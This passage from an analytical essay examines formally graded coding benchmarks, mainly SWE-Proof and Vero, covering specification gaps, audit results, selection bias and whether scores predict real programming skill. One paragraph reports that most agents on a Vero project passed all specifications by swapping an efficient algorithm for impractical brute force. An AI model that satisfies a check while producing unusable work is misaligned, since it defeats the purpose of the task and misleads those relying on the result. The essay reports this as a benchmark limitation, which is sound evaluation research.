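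Some of those 134 patches may be acceptable, because the audit treats the official patch as right even where the issue doesn't specify the behaviour. One issue from the machine-learning library scikit-learn proposes limiting certain thresholds to at most 1. The official patch instead sets the first threshold to infinity, and the hidden test requires that value, so a programmer who followed the issue's proposal would fail.

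A correct formal specification raised the success rate from 85% to about 95%. Roughly three of those ten points come from revealing which functions to change. In addition, 11 Lean specifications and 37 Velvet ones describe behaviour missing from the issue, such as the infinite threshold. This could explain up to 2.2 of the 10.2 points gained in Lean and up to 7.4 of the 9.0 gained in Velvet.

English specifications helped even more on the hidden tests, but Ma and colleagues argue that only formal ones solve the problem of incomplete tests. Auditors faulted enough of the patches written from English specifications to lower that score from 97.8% to 80.0%, whereas requiring a proof lowered the formal scores by less than one point on average. However, the audit compares the agent's whole Python patch with the official one, while the verifier checks a model of the functions that the specification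 mentions. The published comparison doesn't include the same audit of patches from the formal setting, so it can't show that they had fewer faults.

Agents gained nothing from writing their own specifications. When Ma and colleagues tested this skill separately, only 56% of Opus 4.8's specifications passed an audit by language models. The most common fault, affecting 42.5% of them, was covering too little of the task. A fix may involve several functions, and even a perfect specification of one doesn't constrain the others. Ma and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which the best model passed only 20.2% of repository-scale specification tasks.

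### What the SWE-Proof specifications leave out

The same method worked on most of SWE-bench Pro, whose patches are about ten times as large. Of its 266 Python tasks, 242 passed every check with all three verifiers. Another 22 failed with all three, because their hidden tests depend on something other than the values the code computes. Sixteen of those 22 only rename or move code. One renames six commands in a web browser, so a specification of what the commands do would fit the old code equally well.

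The specifications do not cover more functions when patches are larger. With Nagini, they cover an average of 1.2 functions per task in SWE-bench Pro and 1.4 in SWE-bench Verified, although the average patch changes 146 lines in Pro and 14 in Verified. Ma and colleagues explain that a large patch often spreads one change in behaviour over many small edits. It is reasonable to choose what to prove on that basis, but a programmer has to get the other edits right too, and only tests check those.

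A more basic limit is that none of the proofs is about the project's Python code. The Lean proof for the Matplotlib issue is about a Lean program whose coordinates are exact fractions. The lack of rounding doesn't matter much here, since finding the largest of several numbers requires none. But a fraction can't be NaN, which Matplotlib users often enter for missing data. Nagini checks Python, but only a simplified version, in which text may be represented as a sequence of whole numbers.

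An agent must write its solution twice, once for the verifier and once as a normal patch. Three language-model judges then decide whether the two versions match, and they accepted 99.3% of pairs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the versions match and the axioms are true, and that they tested these assumptions but did not prove them.

The method also needs a correct patch to start from, so it can grade new attempts at problems that somebody has already solved, but it can't supply a specification for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

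### Vero

Tan points out that DafnyBench, although nearly solved, doesn't fully test proofs that depend on the rest of a repository. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such proofs, with 43 Lean projects of several modules each. The agent writes the program itself in Lean, so the proof applies directly to that program rather than to a separate model of it.

Each project comes with data types, the names and types of its functions, and specifications. Altogether, there are 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. In Ye and colleagues' example of a bank ledger, one specification requires a new account to start with a balance of zero:

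```
∀ id ledger,
  accountExists id ledger = false →
  getBalance id (createAccount id ledger) = some 0
```

An agent solves a project only if it proves every specification within 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort solved 27 of the 43 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8, and GPT-5.5 at its default effort and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 2 each. No agent completed any of the ten hardest projects, even when it was given finished code and only had to write the proofs. Newer models would probably do better.

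The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications, and the agents often failed on the same ones. In a project about a smart contract, every agent proved the same 17 of 23 specifications. Those 17 concern single calls to the contract, while the other six concern every state that the blockchain can reach, so proving them requires finding an invariant that holds across any sequence of calls.

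Vero also lets an agent prove that specifications are faulty, by showing that no program satisfies one, that several contradict each other or, if the code is supplied, that the code doesn't meet them. For example, an agent proved in one line that two specifications for the Base64 format, which uses `=` as padding, contradict each other. One required a function to accept `=`, while the other required it to reject every character between `9` and `A` in the standard character order, a range that includes `=`.

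While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues confirmed 38 faulty specifications in nine projects this way and repaired them all before the experiments. Opus 4.8 found 33 of them and Codex found 30, including 25 that both found. Given this overlap, a third agent might not have found many more. Like the disproofs in VERINA, this method can't detect a weak specification, so people still had to review every one.

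Like the specification of `Max`, Vero's specifications don't cover speed. One Vero project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its original code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but hard to verify. Three of the four agents replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved that it met all 19 specifications. For 20 workers and 20 jobs, that program would have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments.

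### How biased the selection is

Ye and colleagues chose projects that people use, that cover varied subjects and sizes, and that could be translated faithfully into a Lean project of moderate size. Thirteen came from Dafny, Verus or Rocq, and 30 from Python libraries for tasks such as wrapping text, comparing version numbers and handling internet addresses.

The translation requirement excludes a lot of software. Ye and colleagues name the main gap as concurrent protocols and protocols whose correctness depends on the order of events over time. The list also has no web application, database server or user interface. They left out some translated projects that never reached release quality, and they include no maintenance tasks, in which an agent changes a verified program without breaking its proofs.

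SWE-Proof is better evidence that ordinary code can have a formal specification. For it, Ma and colleagues used all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which other people had assembled for a different purpose. Its tasks from SWE-bench Pro include a configuration tool, a library website and a web browser, none of which seems a typical subject for formal verification. But SWE-bench Verified had already been screened for clear issues and fair tests, and most of its fixes are tiny, with the median patch adding four lines and removing two.

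Formally graded tasks are therefore less biased towards unusual code than the function-level benchmarks suggest, provided the grader accepts assumptions about the surrounding program. They are still strongly biased towards work whose requirements are already settled. Vero gives agents every specification in advance, and each SWE-Proof specification describes a change that developers had already agreed on and tested, whereas much of the work in SWE-chat went into reaching such a change.

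### Whether scores predict success at ordinary work

No published study seems to have compared many models' scores on formally graded tasks with their success at ordinary programming. SWE-Proof tested only one model, and Vero tested only three. Opus 4.8 fixed 85% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, as judged by tests, and solved 19% of the projects in Vero. One model's scores aren't enough to establish whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other.

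The closest evidence compares issues instead of models. When Opus 4.8 wrote both a specification and a patch, the specification failed the audit for 92% of the issues it didn't fix and 51% of those it did. The patch passed the hidden tests about 97% of the time when the specification passed the audit, and about 75% of the time when it failed. A good specification is therefore a sign that the patch is more likely to work. But an easy issue makes both the specification and the patch easier to write, and telling the agent to write a specification didn't help it fix more issues.

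Other results suggest that scores on formally graded tasks may be only weakly related to skill at real programming work. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 was much better at writing programs than at proving them correct. In Vero, GPT-5.5's typical project at the highest effort had 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof. In the projects they failed, agents wrote about as much program code as in those they solved, but about half as much proof. Differences between scores on such benchmarks have probably reflected skill at proof more than skill at programming.

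A useful study would give the same models formally graded tasks and recent issues from real projects, then check whether adding formal scores to ordinary test scores better predicts success on the real issues. A correlation would not be enough, since newer models tend to do better at almost everything. The study would also need a better measure of success than hidden tests, given how many differences they missed in SWE-Proof. One candidate is the share of an agent's code that developers keep, which Baumann and colleagues put at 59%. However, developers may also keep bad code they haven't read carefully.
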